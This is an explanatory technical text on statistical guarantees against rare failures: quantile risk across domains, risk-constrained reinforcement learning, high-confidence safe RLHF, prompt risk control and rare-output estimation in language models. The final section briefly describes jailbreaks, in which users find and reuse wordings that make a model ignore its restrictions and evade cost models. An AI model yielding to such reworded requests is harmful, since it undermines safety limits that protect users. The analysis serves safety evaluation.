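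1. Compute the model's mean loss in each training domain.
2. Replace each of these risks with a small normal curve centred on it, and average the curves to get a smooth distribution.
3. Find the α-quantile of this distribution numerically.
4. Adjust the model's weights to lower that quantile.

By default, the width of each curve is the standard deviation of the risks times (4/3m)^0.2, where m is the number of domains.

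Suppose a model has risks of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 in five training domains. If domains are independent draws, a sixth has a one-in-six chance of having a higher risk than all five. Without smoothing, the estimated quantile at every level above 80% would be 1.8, which excludes that possibility. Smoothing gives the distribution a tail beyond the largest observed risk, which puts the 95% quantile at 2.01 and the 99% quantile at 2.21.

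The length of that tail depends on the chosen curve, because five domains contain almost no information about a 99% quantile. A simpler version of the algorithm fits a single normal distribution to the risks, so the estimated quantile is

mean risk + z_α × standard deviation of the risks,

where z_α is the standard normal quantile. This gives 1.92 at the 95% level instead of 2.01.

The formula can also give a lower estimate for a worse model. If the risk in the easiest domain rises from 1.0 to 1.1 and the others stay the same, the mean rises slightly but the standard deviation falls by more, and the estimated 95% quantile drops from 1.92 to 1.89. A true quantile cannot fall when one domain gets worse and none gets better. The estimate falls because the formula uses the spread of the observed risks to predict the spread across new domains.

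V-REx, an earlier method that David Krueger and colleagues published in 2021, relies on the same idea. It minimises the sum of the risks plus a multiple of their variance. Eastwood and colleagues argue that their α is easier to interpret than this multiple because α is meant to be the probability of success in a new domain.

### When the method finds causes

As α approaches 1, z_α grows without limit, so the algorithm eventually selects a model with equal risk in every training domain, if one exists. Under some conditions, this model is the causal predictor, which uses only the causes of the outcome.

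Eastwood and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome Y that has one measured cause and one measured effect:

Y = cause + noise with variance 2,
effect = Y + noise with variance v.

Only v differs between domains. The best linear predictors give the effect some weight b and the cause a weight of 1 − b, and their mean squared error is

2(1 − b)² + v·b².

Suppose v is 1 in one training domain and 3 in the other. The table also includes a new domain where the effect is a much noisier measure of the outcome.

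| Objective | Weight b on the effect | Risk at v = 1 | Risk at v = 3 | Risk at v = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 5.50 |
| Lowest maximum | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 3.92 |
| Normal estimate, α = 99% | 0.27 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 2.56 |
| Normal estimate, α → 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The causal predictor, in the last row, does worse than the top two predictors in both training domains and beats the minimax predictor only where v is above 8. If v were 1 in half of all domains and 3 in the rest, the true quantile at any level above 50% would be lowest at b = 0.4, and nobody would have reason to prefer the causal predictor. The algorithm chooses it because the tail of the estimated distribution has no upper limit. In the researchers' simulation, v had no upper limit, so the causal predictor also had the lowest true quantile as α approached 1.

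The theorem on recovering causes covers linear predictors with squared error, when the outcome Y is a linear function of measured variables plus noise. The domains must differ enough to separate causes from effects, for example through a shift in each effect. The causal predictor must also have the same risk in every domain. If the noise in Y, rather than v, varied between domains, predicting from the effect alone would give equal risks, and the method would choose that predictor. A user may still want this, because the causal predictor's error would grow without limit as Y became noisier.

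The theorem also depends on the smoothing rule. It does not cover a popular alternative that sets the width of the curves partly by the spread of the middle half of the risks, because that spread can be zero when one domain is far worse than the others.

### How many domains a claim needs

The bound for testing a fixed controller on random plants also applies to a fixed predictor tested on random domains. The largest risk among N independent domains falls below the 95% quantile with probability at most 0.95^N, which drops below 5% at N = 59. The table's last column gives the highest quantile level for which the largest observed risk is an upper bound with 95% confidence.

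| Independent domains | Confidence that the largest risk bounds the 95% quantile | Level supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 22% |
| 5 | 23% | 55% |
| 48 | 91% | 94% |
| 59 | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 97% |
| 299 | almost 100% | 99% |

With five domains, a developer can be 95% confident only that the risk in about half of new domains will be no higher than the largest observed. With more domains, the developer can use a less strict bound. For example, with 93 domains, the second-largest observed risk is enough to bound the 95% quantile with 95% confidence.

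These figures assume that the developer knows the risk in each domain exactly. If 59 hospitals each label 1,000 scans, adding 6 percentage points to the largest measured error rate covers the measurement error in all 59 at once, again with 95% confidence. With 100 scans each, the developer must add 19 points. Labelling more scans per hospital makes each risk estimate more precise, but it does not make up for sampling too few hospitals.

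A trained predictor needs more domains because the training algorithm chose it for its low risk on the training domains. A network might recognise each training hospital from marks its scanner leaves on the image, and learn rules that work only there. Its largest risk across the training hospitals could then be close to zero even if it failed in every new one. If a developer picks one predictor from 1,000 fixed candidates, 194 domains are enough for the guarantee to hold for all of them. Applying the same argument to every possible setting of a million 32-bit network weights gives about 430 million domains, but the argument is too crude for neural networks to treat this as a real requirement.

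Eastwood and colleagues prove a bound that allows for training. With high probability over the training data, every predictor in the class satisfies

true quantile at level α − s ≤ estimated quantile at level α + r.

The error r shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows, and s shrinks as the number of domains grows. If s is 5 percentage points, a model trained at the 95% level has a guarantee for 90% of new domains. Unlike Garg and colleagues' bound, this one limits the share of domains in which the model does badly, and it assumes nothing about the kind of shift.

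But the bound is far too loose for the data sets in use. It depends on how many shapes the estimated distribution of risks can take, which is one reason for smoothing that distribution. Even with only one possible shape and no measurement error, the published constants would require about 130,000 domains for an s of 5 points and 95% confidence. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that α has a less precise meaning when there are few domains.

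A developer can avoid the problem by keeping some domains out of training. With 100 hospitals, the developer could train the model on data from 41, freeze it, and test it on the other 59. The count of 59 then applies regardless of the training method.

### Results with many domains

In a simulation of the cause-and-effect example with 1,000 domains and 200,000 examples in each, the predictor trained for each tested level had the lowest risk at that level, as intended. The estimates became less accurate with fewer domains.

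The main test on real data used iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The task is to identify 182 species. Each camera site is a domain, with 243 sites for training and 48 for testing. The table gives the mean and quantiles of the risk over the test sites. GroupDRO is a worst-case method that minimises the largest risk among the training domains.

| Training | Mean | 50% quantile | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Maximum |
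|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, α = 25% | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.48 | 5.03 | 5.26 |
| Quantile, α = 50% | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, α = 75% | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
| Quantile, α = 90% | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 99% | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

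Training at the 90% level reduced the 90% quantile by a third and the mean by a quarter compared with ordinary training. GroupDRO did worse than ordinary training even on the maximum, which supports the argument that worst-case training can be too conservative.

The α used in training matches the test results less closely than the theory suggests. Of the five quantile-trained models, only those trained at 90% and 99% had the lowest test risk at their own level. With 48 test sites, the 90% quantile depends on about the fifth-worst site and the 99% quantile on the worst one or two.

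Quantile training also beat ordinary training on mean risk, which is odd because ordinary training is supposed to minimise the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 sites may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the benchmark's test sites are harder than its training sites. Another possible reason is that every quantile-trained model started from a network that had already finished ordinary training, then trained further at a separately chosen learning rate. A fairer comparison would have given the ordinary network the same extra training. Accuracy rose only from 71.5% to 73.3% at α = 90%, so part of the reduction in risk may have come from mistakes made with less confidence.

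On the molecular graph benchmark, which has 44,930 training domains, the differences were small except in the maximum. Training at the 99% level lowered the 99% quantile from 0.49 to 0.46 and raised the mean only slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053. The maximum fell from 16.04 to 7.16, but it is unreliable on this benchmark.

### Results with few domains

ColoredMNIST is a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour predicts the answer 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. Shape predicts it 75% of the time in every domain. Ordinary training reached 27.9% accuracy in the test domain because it relied on colour. Quantile training reached 71.4% and V-REx 71.6%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on grey digits. Both methods needed a period of ordinary training first, and without it they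 reached only 53.4% and 55.2%.

This experiment tested whether the method could find a stable feature, and it provides little evidence about failure probabilities. The researchers set the failure level 1 − α at e⁻¹⁰⁰ (less than 10⁻⁴³) or lower. Two domains are too few to support a claim about so small a probability, so α acted only as a penalty on unequal risks. The penalty grows very slowly with α, since z_α is about 3 at 99.9% and 14 at 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰, which may explain the extreme settings. The researchers used data from the test domain to choose every method's settings, as is usual on this benchmark.

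DomainBed is a group of image benchmarks. Eastwood and colleagues used five, each with only four or six domains, and reported the average accuracy with each domain in turn held out of training. Ordinary training averaged 63.3%, quantile training 64.1% and CORAL, which makes a network's internal features statistically similar across domains, 64.6%. When they instead chose settings using the test domain, quantile training's lead over ordinary training shrank to 0.1 points. They drew α at random between 50% and 99% and kept the value that worked best, so here too they tuned α rather than choosing it according to how much failure was acceptable.

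They point out that averages over so few domains cannot show how a method performs in the tail. The averages also hide large differences between domains. In DomainNet, one of the five benchmarks, models trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 59.6% of photographs but only 12.2% of quick drawings when each was the new domain.

### Are domains independent draws?

The domains in these benchmarks are mostly not random samples. Photographs, paintings and quick drawings are not a random sample of visual styles, and ColoredMNIST reverses the colours in its test domain by design. A level of 95% has no clear meaning for such data, however many domains there are.

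Hospitals are a better case because they can be sampled from a real list. Eastwood and colleagues propose training on 100 randomly chosen US hospitals, which deals with the problem of shared funders and suppliers more fully than they suggest. On any given day, a fixed model has a fixed risk at each hospital on the list. If the developer picks hospitals by lottery, the lottery makes the draws independent, even if half of the hospitals have the same scanner.

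Shared suppliers matter when the developer samples in some other way. Suppose hospitals belong to chains of ten, the model has the same risk throughout a chain, and the developer recruits ten whole chains. The 100 hospitals then amount to only ten independent draws, so the confidence that the largest risk bounds the 95% quantile falls from 99.4% to 40%, even if the developer chose the chains at random.

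A lottery also fails if some of the chosen hospitals refuse to take part. Suppose 10% of all hospitals would refuse, perhaps because their records are disorganised. A guarantee for 95% of the willing hospitals then covers only 85.5% of the full list, and the model may fail at every hospital that would refuse.

Change over time is the hardest problem, because a random sample cannot include hospitals that do not exist yet or scanners that nobody has built. Changes after deployment can also affect many hospitals at once. If one supplier updates the software in 30% of them, the model could fail in all of those in the same week, even though its risk was low in at least 95% of hospitals when it was tested. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that future methods could use knowledge of how domains depend on one another, for instance over time.

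A developer can at least check whether the assumption has failed. If a limit on the risk holds in 95% of domains, about 2.4 of 48 new domains should exceed it on average. Eight or more would exceed it in only about one in 400 such checks, so that result would be good evidence that the new domains differ from the old ones. The check needs labelled data from the new domains, and it can detect a change only after the model has begun to fail.

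## Rare failures in reinforcement learning and language models, from 2015

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to make a series of decisions, such as those needed to steer a robot across a warehouse. The system chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, and one complete attempt at the task is called an episode. The total penalty in an episode depends partly on chance, and ordinary reinforcement learning minimises its mean.

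A limit on the mean cost does not by itself make bad episodes rare enough. Suppose a robot may do at most $1 of damage per trip on average. One policy scrapes a shelf on every trip, doing $1 of damage. Another does $10,000 of damage on one trip in 10,000 and none on the rest. Both policies meet the limit. If the cost is instead 1 for a trip with a collision and 0 for any other, the mean cost is the probability of a collision, so limiting the mean also limits that probability.

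### Constraints on bad episodes

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, kept the mean cost as the objective and added a limit on the tail:

minimise over policies: E[C], subject to Pr[D ≥ d] ≤ ε.

Here C is the total cost of an episode, D is a second total, such as damage, that can also be the same as C, and d is the limit. Their other version requires the CVaR of D, which is its mean over the worst fraction ε of episodes, to be at most d.

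They handle the constraint with a Lagrangian, which charges a price λ for breaking it. For the CVaR version, the policy minimises

E[C] + λ × (CVaR of D − d),

while λ rises for as long as the constraint fails. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run many episodes with the current policy.
2. Raise the threshold t if more than a share ε of episodes have damage of t or more, and lower it if fewer do.
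3. Adjust the policy to make costly episodes less likely, with an extra penalty of λ/ε for each unit of damage above t.
4. Raise λ if the estimated CVaR is above d, and lower it if the estimate is below d.

The threshold changes fastest and the price slowest, so each has time to settle before the next one moves much.

The chance-constrained version needs no separate threshold, because the algorithm can count the episodes with damage of d or more. Counting works better here than in training a classifier, where small changes to the losses usually leave the number above a fixed limit unchanged. A reinforcement learning policy chooses its actions at random, so a small adjustment to the policy slightly changes the probability of each episode, and the total probability of a bad episode changes smoothly.

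A good policy for these problems must also depend on the damage so far, since a robot that has used up most of its allowance should take fewer risks. Chow and colleagues therefore give some of their policies the remaining allowance as an input.

They tested the algorithms on a buyer who must decide when to accept a price that doubles or halves in each period. Waiting has a small cost, and the limit on the total cost was 3 at the 95% level. The actor-critic methods in the table use a learned estimate of future costs, whereas the policy gradient methods use only the total costs of completed episodes.

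| Method | Constraint | Mean cost | 95% quantile | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | None | 1.18 | 4.01 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient | Chance | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic | None | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic | Chance | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |

The actor-critic policy with a chance constraint kept the 95% quantile of its cost within the limit of 3. However, the average cost of its worst 5% of episodes was higher than that of the unconstrained policy, because a chance constraint does not restrict how far costs can exceed the limit.

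However, the published settings do not fit these numbers. As printed, the formula makes every purchase cost at least 5 before discounting. If the formula was meant to cap the cost at 5 instead, a buyer who accepted the opening price of 1 would always pay 1, which beats every policy in the table. The experiment therefore illustrates the trade-off between mean and tail better than it shows that the algorithms find good policies.

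Chow and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to a locally optimal policy as the number of updates goes to infinity. The theorem does not bound the damage done during training or certify the policy a developer has when training stops. To certify that policy, the developer can freeze it and test it on new episodes, as with any other controller.

### Staying in a safe set

For many robots the main concern is to stay out of certain states, such as contact with a wall. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, require the robot to remain in a safe set S₀ for the whole episode with high probability:

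Pr[s_t is in S₀ for every step t from 0 to T] ≥ 1 − ε,

where s_t is the robot's state at step t. This is a joint chance constraint, with one requirement for each step.

A standard learning algorithm cannot optimise the joint probability directly, because it works with sums of rewards over steps. Paternain and colleagues replace the constraint with one on the average step:

average over t of Pr[s_t is in S₀] ≥ 1 − ε/(T + 1).

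There are T + 1 steps, so this limits the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode to ε. An episode that leaves the safe set has at least one unsafe step, so the probability of leaving is also at most ε, and the original guarantee still holds.

The replacement can be much stricter than the original. With 100 steps and an allowed failure probability of 1%, the average step must be safe with probability 99.99%. If a robot that leaves the safe set usually stays outside for ten steps, each failure counts ten times, so the robot is allowed to fail in only 0.1% of episodes rather than 1%.

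The constraint then becomes an ordinary reward. The algorithm gives the robot a bonus for each safe step and raises the bonus when the robot is not safe enough. Paternain and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions and with a flexible enough class of policies, solving the problem this way loses almost nothing, even though the problem is not convex. Choosing the bonus by hand is harder, because its size has no simple relationship to the probability of failure.

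For tasks with no fixed end, the guarantee covers only a chosen number of steps. These tasks use a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which gives later steps less weight. To protect the robot up to step T, the weighted share of unsafe steps must be at most ε × γ^T × (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, this limit is about 37 in a million for 100 steps and 4 in a billion for 1,000 steps, which would be very hard to check by experience.

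These guarantees apply only to a policy that satisfies the constraint, not to the policies the algorithm tries during training. The algorithm has to learn from experience how the robot's surroundings are likely to respond, so the robot may enter unsafe states many times in the process. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents an algorithm that works directly with the joint probability, and analyses how closely it satisfies the constraint.

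### Fine-tuning under a safety constraint

Developers also use reinforcement learning to adjust language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the second model predicts people will prefer. A variant, Safe RLHF, trains a separate model to score harmfulness and requires the mean score to be at most zero.

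Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a Seldonian safety test to this method. They train the model on one set of prompts, using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its cost. They then generate responses to m new prompts and compute

mean cost + q × (standard deviation of the costs) / √m,

where q is a quantile of Student's t distribution, about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large sample. If this bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

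As in the earlier Seldonian work, the probability in this guarantee is over the data, not the outputs. With 90% confidence over the random prompts, the algorithm does not return a model whose *mean* cost exceeds the limit. A model with a cost of −6 on 99% of its responses and 94 on the rest has a mean cost of −5, so it satisfies a limit of zero. In the experiments, the trained models met the constraint on the mean, but the cost model still classified roughly 1% to 3% of responses as harmful.

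To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and never got an unsafe model. This is barely enough to support the claim, since a procedure that failed 10% of the time would pass all 30 trials about 4% of the time. In a single comparison on a larger model, their method met all five cost limits tested, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They also used GPT-4 to compare the harmlessness of the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. It rated their method better on 46 and Safe RLHF better on 29, with 25 ties, but this difference could be due to chance.

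The guarantee also depends on a learned cost model, so a dangerous response counts as safe if the model gives it a low cost. The t-test assumes that the sample mean is roughly normal, which can fail when the average cost depends on very rare, very harmful responses. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts must keep the same distribution after deployment, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

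Other researchers change the training objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method that applies CVaR to RLHF, so that training concentrates on the responses with the lowest rewards. That method fixes the risk level during training. The 2026 paper's single model takes the risk level as an input, so a developer can make it more cautious without retraining.

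### Conformal prediction

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still compute a guarantee for it from held-out data. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) traces this approach to conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated probability.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to send each patient's message to one of 20 departments. For each of 99 past messages, staff record a score that is higher when the model gave the correct department a lower probability. The hospital uses the 95th smallest score as a threshold. For a new message, the system lists every department whose score is at or below the threshold.

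The list contains the correct department with probability at least 95% no matter how bad the model is, but a bad model will produce long lists. The proof assumes only that the 99 past messages and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution would be the same in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 (ignoring ties), and the list misses the correct department only if that rank is above 95.

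This 95% reflects chance in both the choice of past messages and the new message. An unlucky choice of 99 messages could give a threshold that works for only 90% of later ones. To be 95% confident that the threshold works for at least 95% of messages, the hospital would have to use the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. This stronger guarantee requires the messages to be independent draws from one distribution, a slightly stricter condition than exchangeability.

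### Choosing a prompt with a guarantee

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, apply guarantees of this kind to the instructions that a company adds to every user's query. In their example, a company wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's responses have a toxicity score below 0.05. It has five instructions and five sample conversations, which make 25 candidate prompts. With 500 held-out queries, a simple version of the procedure would be:

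1. Fix the 25 prompts before looking at the held-out queries.
2. Generate a response to each query with each prompt, and score its toxicity.
3. Divide the 5% chance of a false guarantee by 25, which leaves 0.2% for each prompt.
4. Keep every prompt for which at most 21 of the 500 responses score 0.05 or more.
5. Deploy any of the remaining prompts, such as the one with the most helpful responses.

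The number 21 comes from the binomial distribution. If a prompt produced toxic responses to 7.5% of queries, 500 queries would yield 37.5 toxic responses on average, and 21 or fewer only 0.18% of the time. A company testing a single prompt could allow 27. The company can use the same 500 queries to make the choice in the last step, because the guarantee covers all the remaining prompts at once.

Snell and colleagues' method, quantile risk control, bounds the whole distribution of losses rather than a single quantile. It sorts the held-out losses and calculates, for each one, a lower bound on the share of all cases with a loss no higher. All these bounds hold at once with the stated confidence. Between the observed losses, and above the largest, the method assumes the worst that the bounds allow. This gives a pessimistic version of the distribution, from which a company can compute a bound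 on the mean, any quantile or CVaR, even if it chooses the measure afterwards.

The bounds hold for any distribution because they depend only on ranks. If the losses are continuous, the share of cases below the largest of 500 sampled losses has the same distribution as the largest of 500 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1.

Bounds on the tail can be loose. On a benchmark of photographs with several objects in each, Snell and colleagues' best method guaranteed a CVaR of at most 0.419 at 95% confidence, when the actual value was 0.207. A method based on the older Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a bound of 0.971, where the maximum possible value is 1. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) also finds that quantile risk control tends to overestimate risk, which can lead a company to reject prompts that are good enough.

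Both methods assume that the held-out queries are independent draws from the distribution the system will face. A company that rewrites a rejected prompt needs new queries to test it, just as a retrained controller needs new test data. Zollo and colleagues extend some of their bounds to cases where later queries come from a different distribution than the held-out ones, but a company must still know something about how the two differ.

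Unlike the fine-tuning guarantee, this one limits the share of bad outputs, but the limit of 7.5% is high. A chatbot that answered a million queries a day could produce 75,000 toxic responses a day and still meet the guarantee.

### Failures too rare to sample

At a large scale, even a tiny probability of failure matters. If a model fails on one query in ten million and answers a billion queries a day, the expected number of failures is

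10⁻⁷ × 10⁹ = 100 a day.

Random testing can rule out such a rate only with a very large sample. The table shows what a developer can conclude with 95% confidence from a test with no failures, provided the test queries are random draws from the queries users will send.

| Test queries, none of which fail | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
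| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in ten million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether a developer could estimate such probabilities with far fewer runs. They chose a narrow task that they could check, in which the model failed if its top choice for the next token was a particular token. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight specified distributions, such as English words or fragments of computer code. The models were small, with one, two or four layers.

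For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton first ran about 4.3 billion random inputs and picked 256 tokens whose probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, in which random sampling would almost never produce any of these tokens. (The true values are themselves rough at the lower end, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.)

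One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the failure more common and then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a failure occurs only when an input contains a certain pair of tokens, which happens once in a million inputs. A method that puts the pair in 10% of its samples will find the failure easily. It then counts each failure as 0.00001 instead of 1, which brings the estimate back to one in a million. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find tokens that might cause the failure. One version changed the probability of each token separately, and the other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could also find combinations of tokens.

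If the search misses every input that causes the failure, importance sampling gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore tried methods that work without an observed failure. Their main method, quadratic logit decomposition, starts from the list of numbers a language model computes from the input just before it scores the possible next tokens. The method splits this list into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Combining the first part from each run with the second part from every run turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This helps when a failure requires both parts to be unusual and each has been unusual only in separate runs.

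Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best overall. The measure of error was

p/q − log(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the measure penalises false reassurance more heavily. It is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to minimise this error. A developer would not know the true probabilities, and would have to fit the curve on more common failures and hope that it also suited rarer ones.

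*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that produces them. The decomposition method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent and the numbers inside language models include extreme values. The paper proposes another measure of error and a method that, like multilevel splitting, writes a small probability as a product of larger ones.

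The failures in these experiments are still very different from the ones that developers worry about most. A computer can instantly check whether a model's next token is the target, but deciding whether a long answer gives dangerous advice requires a judge that may make mistakes. Importance sampling also requires the probability of each input, and nobody can write down the distribution of real users' queries.

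### Extrapolating from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the most dangerous queries in a small test to predict what will happen in a large deployment. It fits extreme-value distributions, which describe how the largest value in a sample grows with sample size, and extends the fitted line on a plot with logarithmic scales.

As an invented example, suppose a developer can estimate the probability that a model fails on each test query, even when that probability is very small. The highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000, so it rises tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries. If the pattern continues, the highest probability should reach 1% in a deployment with a million queries and close to 100% in one with 100 million.

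Such forecasts are sensitive to the slope of the line. If the highest probability rose only 6.3-fold with each tenfold increase in queries beyond 10,000, the worst of 100 million queries would cause a failure about 16% of the time, instead of nearly always. The paper leaves uncertainty estimates for its forecasts and tests of whether an evaluation set captures the tail to future work. It suggests updating the forecasts during deployment, when real queries would show whether the pattern still holds.

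The method has an advantage over searching for the worst query because it estimates the failures that ordinary use will produce. As the paper points out, a search can find failures too rare for any user to encounter, and it can also miss common ones by testing the wrong queries.

### When users search for failures

An estimate of the failure rate based on ordinary use is too low when users deliberately look for failures. Wu and Hilton make this point about "jailbreaks", inputs that users design to make a model ignore its restrictions. People reuse a query once they know it works, so one that almost never occurs by chance becomes common.

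Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day and fails on one ordinary query in ten million, or about 100 a day. Some users then discover a wording that makes it fail half the time. If one query in a million uses that wording, it adds 500 failures a day. If one in 10,000 does, it adds 50,000. The original estimate is still correct for ordinary queries, but they now cause only 0.2% of the failures.

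Finding the wording may also take much less effort than the original probability suggests. A user who sent random queries would need about seven million attempts for an even chance of a failure. Most people who look for failures do not search at random, since they can vary a request that almost worked or copy one that worked on another model. The probability of failure under ordinary use therefore does not determine how many attempts they need.
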